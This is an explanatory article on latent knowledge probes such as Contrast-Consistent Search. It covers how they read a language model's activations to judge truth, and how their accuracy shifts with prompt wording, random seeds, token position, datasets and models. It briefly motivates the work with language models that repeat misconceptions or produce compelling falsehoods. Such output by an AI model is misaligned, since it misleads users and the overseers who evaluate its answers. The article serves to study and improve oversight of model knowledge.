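# How latent knowledge probes vary with prompt templates, random seeds and model choice

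## What is a latent knowledge probe, and what choices go into building one?

A latent knowledge probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to sort statements by whether the model represents them as true or false. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at a given layer (one of its successive stages of computation) for a given token (a word or part of a word) while processing a text. Most of these probes are linear, meaning they project the activation onto one direction and convert the result into a probability. Training the probe does not change the language model. The probe's accuracy can vary with the wording of the prompt, the random numbers from which training starts, the layer and the model, although none of these changes the facts.

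*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who trained them on image-recognition networks. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) later trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether a language model knows anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) set that dispute aside in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They care that something in the model's weights produces consistently successful predictions, and that people would like access to it.

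### Why read activations instead of answers

A language model's answers are an unreliable guide to the information inside it, because the usual training objectives do not reward truth as such. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) give several examples in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions. A chatbot optimised for engagement may produce compelling falsehoods. Human raters who score a model's answers will rate an error they cannot detect as highly as a true answer. They argue that larger models will probably not fix this, because the problem lies in the training objective and not in the model's capability. Yet truth is useful for many tasks, so a model may represent it internally even when its output is false.

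They tested the idea by putting a string of absurd questions and answers in front of each prompt (one answer places the 1992 Olympics on the moon). This had little effect on most of their six models. On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the models behaved in much the same way when the answers in the prefix were correct. This weakens the evidence, because the drop may come from the strangeness of the prefix rather than from imitation of falsehood.

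Many researchers train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, but these labels contain human errors, and there may be no labels for questions beyond human ability. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for this kind of work, write that avoiding human labels is sometimes crucial for distinguishing a model's own knowledge from its representation of what humans believe. Farquhar and colleagues also see a conceptual problem, because nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

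Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that label-free methods are most useful where nobody can check them, so a bad probe may go unnoticed until it fails badly. This problem applies to every choice made in building the probe. For example, if two wordings of a prompt produce different classifiers, someone without labels has no direct way to tell which is better.

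### Building one probe

The label-free method of Burns and colleagues is called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. CCS searches the activations for a direction that gives the two opposite truth values. We can illustrate each step with the question "Are cats mammals?"

The experimenter first puts the question into a prompt template, the fixed wording around each question and candidate answer. The simplest template is the question followed by an answer. Longer ones introduce the material ("Consider the following example") or list the options. The experimenter then completes the same question with each of two opposite answers to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes", written x⁺, and "Are cats mammals? No", written x⁻. One of the two is true, but the procedure has no label showing which. The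 experimenter makes a contrast pair for each of several hundred other questions.

Next, the language model processes every text, and the experimenter keeps the activation at the last token of each text, from one chosen layer. The last token is used because, in models that process text from left to right, the activation at each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the final position has access to the whole input, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) notes.

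Every x⁺ ends in "Yes" and every x⁻ in "No", and in the raw activations that difference is likely to swamp any difference in truth. Subtracting the mean x⁺ activation from each x⁺ activation, and the mean x⁻ activation from each x⁻ activation, corrects for this. For example, suppose one coordinate of the activation is 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", and that a true ending adds 1 while a false ending subtracts 1. The "Yes" and "No" values are then 6 and −6 for "Are cats mammals?", and 4 and −4 for "Are cats reptiles?", where "No" is the true ending. The sign depends only on which word came last. With equal numbers of both sorts of question, the two means are 5 and −5. Subtracting them leaves +1 and −1 for mammals and −1 and +1 for reptiles, so the sign is now positive for true endings and negative for false ones.

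The probe turns each normalised activation, written φ̃(x), into a probability:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is a single number called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A projection of 2.2 becomes a probability of about 0.90, and one of −2.2 becomes 0.10. Write p⁺ for the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ for the probability that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts θ and b to make the sum of two penalties, averaged over all the contrast pairs, as small as possible:

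consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, so a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would minimize it. The confidence loss penalizes that solution, but a probe that outputs 0 for everything would minimize the confidence loss alone. The table shows both losses for a consistent pair, the same pair reversed, an inconsistent pair and the uninformative pair.

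| p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Sum | Sum with the symmetric confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column reflects a correction to the original confidence loss, which is small when one of the probabilities is near 0 but takes no account of values near 1. This biases the probe downwards, so if it had to give the same output for every input, the best output would be 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)², which treats values near 0 and near 1 alike. So two papers that both report "CCS" may have minimised slightly different functions.

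The confidence loss also does more than rule out the 0.5 solution, which was its intended purpose. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with one term removed. On Amazon product reviews, the full loss gave 93% accuracy, the confidence term alone 94%, and the consistency term alone 67%. They then tried to rule out the 0.5 solution without the confidence term, by fixing the length of θ and removing directions in which the training data do not vary at all, but the consistency term alone still reached only 64%. They explain that, for a direction of fixed length, probabilities can be extreme only if the activations spread widely along it, so the confidence loss steers training towards directions of high variance, which may concern truth but need not.

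Training begins from a randomly drawn θ and improves it in small steps; Burns and colleagues take 1,000 passes over the data, repeat the whole process ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, the finished probe combines its two probabilities. Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ estimate the chance that the answer is "Yes", and since they rarely agree exactly, the method averages them:

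p̃ = ½ [p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)]

The pair 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.9. The inconsistent pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 0.55, which still counts as an answer because it is above the threshold of 0.5.

The first two rows of the table have identical losses but represent opposite answers to whether cats are mammals. Reversing the direction and the bias turns every p into 1 − p, which swaps the two values in any pair that sums to one. The training procedure can therefore separate the statements into two classes without determining which class means "true". This is the sign ambiguity of label-free probes. Burns and colleagues resolve it in their evaluations by scoring both readings against the correct answers and taking the better one, so they still use labels for this one binary choice.

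They also sketch a way to identify the false class without labels. If the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are reptiles" in different classes, then one is true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" must be false. The class the probe puts that sentence in is therefore the false one. The argument works only if the language model also represents the truth of compound sentences correctly. Laurito and colleagues instead add Platt scaling, an adjustable rescaling of the probe's score whose standard form needs labelled examples.

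### Other probes for comparison

Papers usually report CCS alongside other classifiers that use the same contrast pairs and normalised activations. Comparing the scores helps show how much of a result is due to CCS itself.

CRC-TPC, short for contrastive representation clustering with the top principal component, also comes from Burns and colleagues. It subtracts the x⁻ activation from the x⁺ activation within each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. Pairs that fall on one side of zero along this direction form one class, and the rest form the other. The reasoning is that the two texts in a pair are almost identical except in truth, so truth should account for most of the difference left after normalisation. CRC-TPC uses no consistency loss or random starting direction, but the sign ambiguity remains.

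K-means looks for two clusters in the same differences instead of a direction. It starts from random cluster centres, assigns each pair to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Farquhar and colleagues use it alongside CRC-TPC and resolve its sign in the same way.

A supervised probe learns from the correct answers, usually by logistic regression on the two activations of each pair joined end to end. Researchers treat its accuracy as a ceiling because it shows how much a linear classifier can extract from these activations when it has the labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that the label-free methods performed near chance on DBpedia, a topic-classification dataset, with the 11-billion-parameter model T5. Logistic regression solved the same task, so the activations did contain the information in linear form.

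A random probe uses a randomly drawn direction instead of a trained one. Farquhar and colleagues draw it from the distribution used to initialize CCS, and Canavan and colleagues draw it uniformly from all directions. Its accuracy is a baseline for trained probes, because none of that accuracy comes from training the probe.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) proposes a different baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of each statement and no activations. On most datasets of true and false statements, this classifier scores close to chance. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.50, while published supervised probes on two Llama 2 models had scored 0.96 and 0.99. Surface wording therefore does not explain the probes' scores. The random probe instead tests whether training the probe added anything.

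### The free choices

Building a CCS probe requires at least ten choices. The facts being probed, such as whether cats are mammals, give more reason to prefer a particular setting for some of these choices than for others.

- **Template.** The facts rule out only wordings that change the question. Among the rest they favour none, and Farquhar and colleagues find no principled reason of any other kind for picking a particular prompt. They mostly use one template per dataset, while Burns and colleagues average over about nine.

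- **Answer words.** The two answers must exclude each other. "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or "choice 1" and "choice 2" all meet that condition, and cats are mammals under each of them.

- **Token position.** The design of the language model gives a reason to take a token that comes after all the relevant text. It gives none to prefer the answer word over the full stop behind it, and neither do the facts. The choice can still be decisive. For statements about which country a city lies in, Schouten and Bloem measured 99% accuracy for CRC-TPC at the answer word and 51% at the full stop. At the full stop the second principal component, which CRC-TPC ignores, reached 97%.

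- **Layer.** Nothing about cats indicates where in a network the information should sit. Burns and colleagues take the last layer for simplicity, and Farquhar and colleagues mostly use layer 30 of 80 in the model Chinchilla. Canavan and colleagues take the layer at which CCS performs best on an unmodified set of school mathematics problems, which is a sensible rule but one that requires labels.

- **Normalisation.** The reason for subtracting the two means comes from the construction of the pairs, since the "Yes"/"No" difference is, in the words of *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), their "most salient feature". The scale is a matter of taste. Burns and colleagues divide by a quantity based on the average length of the activations, Farquhar and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, and Canavan and colleagues only subtract the mean. The facts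 are silent on all of this.

- **Seed.** The seed is the number that fixes the random starting direction. No fact about the world could favour one seed over another, which makes it the purest case of an arbitrary choice. The distribution from which the direction comes is a choice too, and it differs between papers.

- **Number of runs.** More runs give a better chance of a low loss. Whether a lower loss brings the probe closer to the truth depends on the method, and the facts do not bear on how often to try.

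- **Sign rule.** Here the facts do decide, because only one of the two readings is correct. The difficulty is access to them. Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random true item above a random false one (chance is 0.5), and computing that takes labels.

- **Dataset.** The facts give some guidance: the questions need definite answers, and both answers should occur about equally often. In the invented example above, if "Yes" were correct every time, the means would be 6 and −6 and subtraction would erase the truth along with the wording. Practice is less tidy. When Canavan and colleagues trained only on correct solutions to mathematics problems, CCS and the principal-component method did get significantly worse, but training only on incorrect solutions left them as good as before or better, which surprised the researchers.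 Whether film reviews or mathematics problems make the better training material for a probe of truth in general is something the facts leave open.

- **Model.** Cats are mammals whichever model processes the sentence, but models differ in what they represent, and a weak one may not represent the answer to a hard question at all. A change in accuracy from one model to another can therefore reflect a real difference in knowledge. A change from one seed to another, with the same model and the same activations, cannot.

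## How much does the result depend on the random seed?

The random seed can change a probe's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points or not at all, depending on the dataset and the token that supplies the activations. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes that differed only in their random starting direction. On statements about which country a city is in, all thirty seeds gave about 99% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. This happens because the CCS loss can have several minima, and the starting direction affects which one training reaches.

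### Why different starts can give different probes

Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it tends to end in a local minimum, a point where any small change to θ would raise the loss. An invented example with two coordinates shows how there can be more than one local minimum. Suppose a normalised activation has a "truth" coordinate, which is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and a "tone" coordinate, which is 1 for a cheerful text and −1 for a gloomy one. Every contrast pair contains a true text and a false one. One of the two is cheerful and the other is gloomy, and the true text is the cheerful one in half of the pairs.

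If θ has length 3 and points along the truth coordinate, the projections in every pair are 3 and −3. The two probabilities are then about 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss is about 0.002. A θ of the same length along the tone coordinate has exactly the same loss. If θ points halfway between the two coordinates, truth and tone cancel out in half of the pairs, and both probabilities in those pairs are 0.5. This raises the average loss to about 0.125. A run therefore ends up at whichever coordinate it starts closer to, and it classifies every question correctly if that is truth but only half of them if it is tone.

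Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so the loss can have many more minima. Schouten and Bloem note that a training set can easily contain fewer texts than there are coordinates. When it does, a linear probe can usually split the training pairs into any two equal halves and still reach a loss close to zero.

### Keeping the best of ten runs

Burns and colleagues give each random starting θ a length of 1. They keep the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which requires no labels and is useful when the bad runs also have a high loss. Suppose the lowest minimum corresponds to truth and each run has a one in five chance of reaching it. Ten runs then have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of reaching it at least once, in which case the rule will pick it.

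However, the rule cannot separate truth from tone in the example above, because both have the same loss. If the tone coordinate were 2 and −2 instead of 1 and −1, tone would have the lower loss, and each additional run would make the rule more likely to pick tone. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues prove that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe sorts the questions by that property and has the lowest possible loss, though that probe may not be linear.

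Experiments also indicate that the loss is a poor guide to accuracy. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) measured the loss on questions outside the training set. A probe that outputs 0.4 for every text has a loss of 0.4² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.2, and some trained probes had a higher loss than that while still classifying most questions correctly. Roger attributes this to overfitting, which the loss on the training questions does not reveal. The probe is often confident and wrong about one text in a pair, but it is usually more confident about the other text, so the average still falls on the correct side of 0.5.

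*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) reports a more striking mismatch in UnifiedQA, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the encoder probe was 52% accurate and the decoder probe was 98% accurate, but the encoder probe gave much more extreme probabilities. Extreme probabilities lower the confidence loss, one of the two terms in the CCS loss, so this term was lower for the less accurate probe. Burns and colleagues had also used the CCS loss to choose between encoder and decoder, and they chose the encoder for a larger version of UnifiedQA.

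Using labels to select a run avoids the mismatch, but the result still depends partly on chance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) trains a probe with each of 100 seeds and keeps the one with the lowest loss on a validation set of examples kept out of training. The paper names the choice of seed as the main source of uncertainty in its probes' results, since another 100 seeds would lead to a different selected probe with a different test score. Resampling the 100 results understates this uncertainty because the same seed is selected repeatedly, so the researchers smooth the results first.

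### Thirty seeds on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem give the most detailed measurements of seed spread, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds with everything else fixed. They used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and trained probes with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets. Five of the datasets contain, respectively, comparisons, Spanish–English translations, statements about cities, Amazon product reviews and IMDb film reviews. SNLI and RTE cover whether one sentence follows from another, the entailment bank set covers logical support between statements, and COPA covers everyday causes and effects. For every dataset, they trained probes both at the answer token and at the full stop after it. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

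| Dataset | Answer token: mean ± seed spread | Answer token: range (median) | Full stop: mean ± seed spread | Full stop: range (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100–100 (100) | 91 ± 0 | 92–92 (92) |
| Translations | 99 ± 0 | 99–99 (99) | 100 ± 1 | 99–99 (99) |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99–99 (99) | 99 ± 0 | 98–99 (98) |
| Amazon | 93 ± 0 | 94–94 (94) | 93 ± 0 | 92–93 (93) |
| IMDb | 87 ± 0 | 86–88 (87) | 87 ± 7 | 87–89 (88) |
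| Entailment bank | 79 ± 10 | 84–87 (86) | 82 ± 16 | 48–94 (93) |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 49–90 (86) | 85 ± 6 | 81–93 (85) |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 51–68 (55) | 48 ± 2 | 47–52 (47) |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 46–61 (50) | 54 ± 7 | 45–68 (57) |

At the answer token, the seed made almost no difference on five datasets and a large difference on the other four. Probing at the full stop instead reduced the spread across seeds from 14 points to 6 on SNLI, but increased it from 10 to 16 on the entailment bank set. At the full stop, at least half of the entailment bank runs reached about 93%, while the worst run was at chance.

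The means and the ranges come from two separate results tables, and they cannot all describe the same runs. For the entailment bank set at the answer token, the mean of 79% is lower than the minimum of 84%, so the true spread there could be 10 points or close to 1. The SNLI figures at the answer token are barely compatible. Half of the runs must score at or above the median of 86%, so a mean of 71% requires the other half to average about 56%. If the figures do belong together, most SNLI runs were either good or close to chance, much like the two-peaked results that Farquhar and colleagues found across seeds after adding distracting words to their prompts.

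### How the two loss terms affect the spread

Schouten and Bloem also measured the seed spread after removing one loss term at a time, on the five datasets where CCS had been stable at the answer token. With the consistency term alone, average accuracy fell to between 60% and 70%, and the seed spread rose from zero to between 6 and 14 points. With the confidence term alone, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%, but the spread was 9 points on IMDb and 8 on the translations. Both terms therefore make the result more repeatable, and the confidence term contributes more.

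A probe can be consistent without detecting anything. If the two texts in a pair have projections of 0.02 and 0.01, both probabilities are very close to 0.5 and the consistency loss is about 0.00006, even though the probe puts both texts on the same side. Projections of 2 and −1.5 separate the texts clearly, but the consistency loss is about 0.004, some seventy times higher. Any direction along which the activations hardly vary will give tiny projections. There are many such directions, so training on consistency alone can settle on many different ones.

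The confidence term counters this with its pull towards directions of high variance. To check for that pull, Schouten and Bloem measured how much of each trained θ lay within the top principal components of the activations. On IMDb, a θ trained for consistency alone had almost no part in them. Adding the confidence term increased that part, and a θ trained for confidence alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the very top component. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two perpendicular ones.)

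The probe's pull towards the most variable features of the activations helps when truth is one of them. Contrast pairs tend to make truth vary this much, particularly at the answer token. When another feature varies more than truth, the probe moves towards that feature instead.

### Solving for the direction directly

Schouten and Bloem argue that a probe should look for *relative* consistency, meaning that the sum of the two projections in a pair should be small compared with the projections themselves. This version of the problem has an exact solution, so it needs no random starting point.

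Take a direction θ of length 1, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the projections of the two normalised activations in pair i. If θ captures a feature that flips between the two texts, then aᵢ and bᵢ have opposite signs, and their sum varies much less than they do separately. The difference between the two amounts of variation is

Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ)² − Σ(aᵢ² + bᵢ²) = 2Σaᵢbᵢ

The best θ makes this expression as negative as possible. The projections 2 and −1.5 have a product of −3, whereas 0.02 and 0.01 have a product of 0.0002, so the tiny projections that scored well on consistency now contribute almost nothing. Maximizing the variation of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ gives the same expression with its sign reversed, and so the same θ.

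In matrix form, let X⁺ and X⁻ hold the normalised activations of the two sorts of text, one row per pair. Then 2Σaᵢbᵢ = θᵀMθ, where

M = X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

Because M is symmetric, the θ that minimises this expression is an eigenvector of M, a direction that M stretches or flips without turning. The solution is the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, the factor by which M stretches it. Standard software computes it directly, leaving only the sign ambiguity. The research group EleutherAI solves its own method, VINC-S, in the same way, and also describes CCS as highly variable between runs.

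Schouten and Bloem call this version difference-relative contrast (DRC). They also tested ratio-relative contrast (RRC), which divides by the variation of the activations instead of subtracting it. On the five datasets where CCS was stable at the answer token, both methods scored within about one point of the median CCS run. On the less stable datasets, they mostly scored between the worst and the best CCS run. At the full stop of the entailment bank set, DRC reached 89% and RRC 90%, far above the worst CCS run (48%) but below the median (93%). A closed-form solution thus protects against an unlucky seed but may not match a typical one. The choice of formula can also matter as much as the seed. On SNLI at the answer token, DRC reached 82% and RRC only 73%.

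### Flat spectra and the COPA case

The calculation produces all the eigenvectors at once, and their eigenvalues show how many directions are strongly contrast-consistent. For the Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue is clearly larger in magnitude than the rest. For COPA two stand out, and for SNLI the values decline gradually. Schouten and Bloem found flatter spectra on exactly those datasets where CCS was less reliable across seeds. This fits the two-coordinate example, where two directions are equally good and the starting point determines which one results. The evidence supports this explanation, but it is a visual comparison of nine datasets in one layer of one model, so it doesn't show how flat a spectrum must be before the seed matters.

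A flat spectrum is also a problem for the closed-form solution. When the top two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the training questions can greatly change the direction of the top eigenvector. The closed-form result doesn't depend on the seed, but it may depend heavily on which questions are in the training set. Schouten and Bloem report one accuracy per dataset for each closed-form method, so they don't measure this dependence.

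A typical COPA question gives a statement such as "The smoke alarm went off" and asks which of two events is the more likely cause, "I lit a candle" or "I burnt my dinner". No method did well on these questions. The median CCS run reached 55% at the answer token and DRC reached 53%. One CCS run reached 68%, which suggests that the model represents something about the answer.

To find out what the top eigenvector represented, Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the largest projections. The burnt dinner scored 3.06 and the candle −2.18. For the premise that a woman filed a restraining order against a man, "The man stalked her" scored 3.32 and "The man called her" −2.48. The direction appeared to separate unpleasant events from pleasant ones. When the two options hardly differed in pleasantness, such as a mother picking up a crying baby and the baby crawling to its mother, both projections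 were close to zero. The two options in a COPA question often differ in sentiment as well as truth, and here sentiment produced the stronger contrast.

The second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the thirty CCS runs, and the second principal component of the differences reached 71%. Schouten and Bloem needed the correct answers to recognise that these directions contained the information. They also identified sentiment by reading examples and did not test the direction against sentiment labels, so that interpretation is plausible but not firmly established.

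### Similar directions on easier datasets

Roger's results seem at first to contradict this. Roger ran CCS with ten seeds on individual datasets, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J (a model trained only to predict the next token). The resulting directions were roughly the same. Roger calls their cosine similarities "pretty big" and adds that even 0.4 is large for activations of this size.

The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is about 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions of UnifiedQA and 0.016 for the 4,096 of GPT-J. A similarity of 0.4 is therefore about 13 standard deviations above zero in UnifiedQA and 26 in GPT-J. The two directions are still 66 degrees apart, but part of any θ may lie in directions along which the training activations do not vary. Two probes that differ only in that part classify every training question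 alike.

The two findings are compatible because Roger only used datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. For GPT-J, Roger's result comes from IMDb alone, where Schouten and Bloem also found no seed spread at the answer token. They found large spreads on datasets such as SNLI, COPA and RTE, where CCS was far less accurate on average. When one contrast-consistent direction clearly dominates, most random initializations lead to it. Easy datasets are more likely to have such a direction, and it is more likely to concern truth.

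Fry and colleagues ran a broader test, training 20 CCS probes for each combination of five datasets and four sets of activations. The average cosine similarity between CCS probes was 0.78, compared with 0.02 for random directions. The table shows six of the twenty combinations. AG News, one of the datasets in the table, is a set of news articles sorted by topic.

| Activations and dataset | Cosine similarity between CCS probes | CCS accuracy | CRC-TPC accuracy | Supervised accuracy |
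|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA decoder, BoolQ | 0.99 | 97.8% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, Amazon | 0.96 | 94.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, RTE | 0.97 | 51.8% | 52.8% | 70.5% |
| UnifiedQA encoder, BoolQ | 0.81 | 52.3% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| DeBERTa, AG News | 0.70 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-Neo, Amazon | 0.30 | 59.5% | 57.3% | 88.0% |

On RTE, twenty seeds found almost the same direction, but a probe along it was barely better than guessing. Agreement between seeds shows that the loss has one dominant minimum for these activations, which need not correspond to truth. The AG News result also qualifies the explanation for Roger's finding, because it shows that information a supervised probe can easily extract does not always stand out without labels. A supervised probe reached 94% there, so the dataset would have passed Roger's filter, yet CCS was at chance and its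 directions were less alike.

Even when seeds agree on a direction, other directions can work nearly as well. Roger trained a CCS probe, then trained another that had to be perpendicular to it, and continued in this way for 20 rounds. Average accuracy fell only slightly. Roger concludes that there are many truth-like directions and that picking out the one that represents the model's beliefs may be hard. In a reply to Roger's post, Burns offers the simpler explanation that many different boundaries will separate true and false texts if the texts form two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space. Burns thinks the important question is whether the 20 probes give different answers to the same questions, which the experiment did not measure.

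### What a closed-form solution leaves unsolved

A closed-form method has no seed spread because it returns the same direction every time it processes the same activations, but that direction can be wrong. In Schouten and Bloem's tests, CRC-TPC, a closed-form method, reached only 56% on the comparisons and 53% on the Amazon reviews at the full stop, while lower-ranked components of the same data reached 94% and 92%. CCS starts randomly, but it averaged 91% and 93% on these two datasets with no seed spread.

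Canavan and colleagues observed a similar failure on LIAR, a collection of political statements with labels for factual correctness and political leaning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each statement was factually correct. The predictions from the top principal component and from CCS both matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness.

Someone who runs CCS on COPA with several seeds can check, without any labels, whether the probes give conflicting answers, which is a possible warning sign. This check doesn't work for DRC, which has no random start and gives the same answers on every run, with an accuracy of 53%. Its eigenvalues can still be used to detect that two directions are competing, but not to tell which one corresponds to the right answer.

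## Why can one training procedure find different features?

CCS can find different features because many properties besides truth let a probe assign opposite, confident probabilities to the two texts in a contrast pair, and so reach an equally low loss. Which feature it finds depends on the activations. Training tends to find a prominent feature, meaning a property of the input that accounts for much of the variation in the activations, whether or not it concerns truth. Farquhar and colleagues support this explanation with two theorems and with experiments in which they add irrelevant features to the prompts.

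### Two theorems about the loss

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It may concern the answer, the topic or even the spelling. The first theorem covers the probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text. This probe has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its final answer to every question is h. The proof only requires putting these values into the formulas:

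consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

p̃ = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Both losses are squares, so no probe can go below zero.

We can check this on "Are cats mammals?" and "Are frogs amphibians?", both of which have the answer "Yes". Let h be 1 if the question contains the letter "g" and 0 otherwise. The table compares a probe for this letter with a probe for truth.

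| Probe | Question | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Cats | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Truth | Frogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Letter "g" | Cats | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Letter "g" | Frogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The letter probe denies that cats are mammals, but its loss is as good as that of the truth probe.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches these values. The second theorem therefore covers any probe and any rule for answering the questions. A new probe keeps the original's two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, on questions where the original agrees with the rule, and replaces them with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ where it disagrees. The new probe follows the rule on every question and has exactly the same loss as the original.

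For example, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 give a consistency loss of 0.49, a symmetric confidence loss of 0.01 and the answer "Yes", since p̃ is 0.55. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.2. Both losses stay the same, but p̃ is now 0.45 and the answer is "No". The theorem requires the symmetric confidence loss because the same change would lower the original confidence loss from 0.64 to 0.01.

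Neither theorem shows that the arbitrary probe is linear. CCS can learn the letter rule only if some direction in the activations separates the texts in the required way, and a language model may have no such direction. This restriction rules out little on a small training set, because a linear probe can usually split so few examples in any way. It matters more for new questions, where the probe needs a feature that the model represents.

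The theorems also don't show that training reaches such a probe. Farquhar and colleagues write that whether it does depends on the prompt, the optimisation algorithm and the model, and that there is no robust argument that any of these will favour knowledge. CCS may still find truth in practice, but the form of the loss is not a reason to expect this, and only experiments can show how often it happens.

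### Random words

Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews from IMDb and completed each once with "positive" and once with "negative" to make a contrast pair. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. They assigned these words at random, so they were unrelated to the reviews. The main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and they trained each type of probe with 50 seeds.

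With the ordinary prompt, all the label-free methods classified the reviews well. With the random words, their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means instead separated the "Banana" questions from the "Shed" questions. The CCS results fell into two clusters, and in a substantial number of runs CCS identified the random word with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in the seed.

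It may seem odd that CCS can detect the random word at all. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a simple "Banana" detector would give them equal probabilities and a high consistency loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* offers an explanation. A language model may represent a combination of two features along a direction of its own, and there is evidence that models do this even for unrelated features. Suppose that one coordinate depends on the answer word and the random word together:

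| Random word | Coordinate after "positive" | Coordinate after "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 |

The average in each column is zero, so the usual normalisation leaves this coordinate unchanged. It has opposite signs in the two texts of every pair, as CCS requires. A probe along this coordinate labels every "Banana" question "positive" and every "Shed" question "negative".

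In this task, a text is true when its answer word matches the review, so truth is also a combination of the answer word with something else in the prompt. The CCS loss cannot distinguish a combination with the review from a combination with a random word.

Results on other datasets support the idea that prominence determines which feature a method finds. On BoolQ, Chinchilla showed a roughly similar pattern, although accuracy was not high even with the ordinary prompt. On DBpedia, the correct choice varied along the top principal component and the random word only along the second. CRC-TPC and k-means therefore classified the topics well despite the random words, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the word.

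The other two models were T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. On film reviews and BoolQ, T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla but with lower accuracy. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant, and label-free probes could often still recover the right answer, although some CCS seeds found the random word there too. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that instruction training explains the difference, which is plausible because the two models have the same architecture and size.

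### A character's stated opinion

Few real datasets have an unrelated word at the end of every text, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a more natural distraction, the opinion of a character called Alice. Their prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, they added that Alice thought it was positive or negative, again chosen at random, and then asked the model for its own answer.

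For Chinchilla, every label-free method predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. The CCS results no longer formed two clusters, so the opinion distracted the probes more consistently across seeds than the random words did. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this effect in both Chinchilla and T5-11B. The effect took several mentions in T5-FLAN-XXL, and the main comparison used five. Even with five mentions, the CCS probes for T5-FLAN-XXL were more divided between Alice's opinion and the correct answer than those for the other models.

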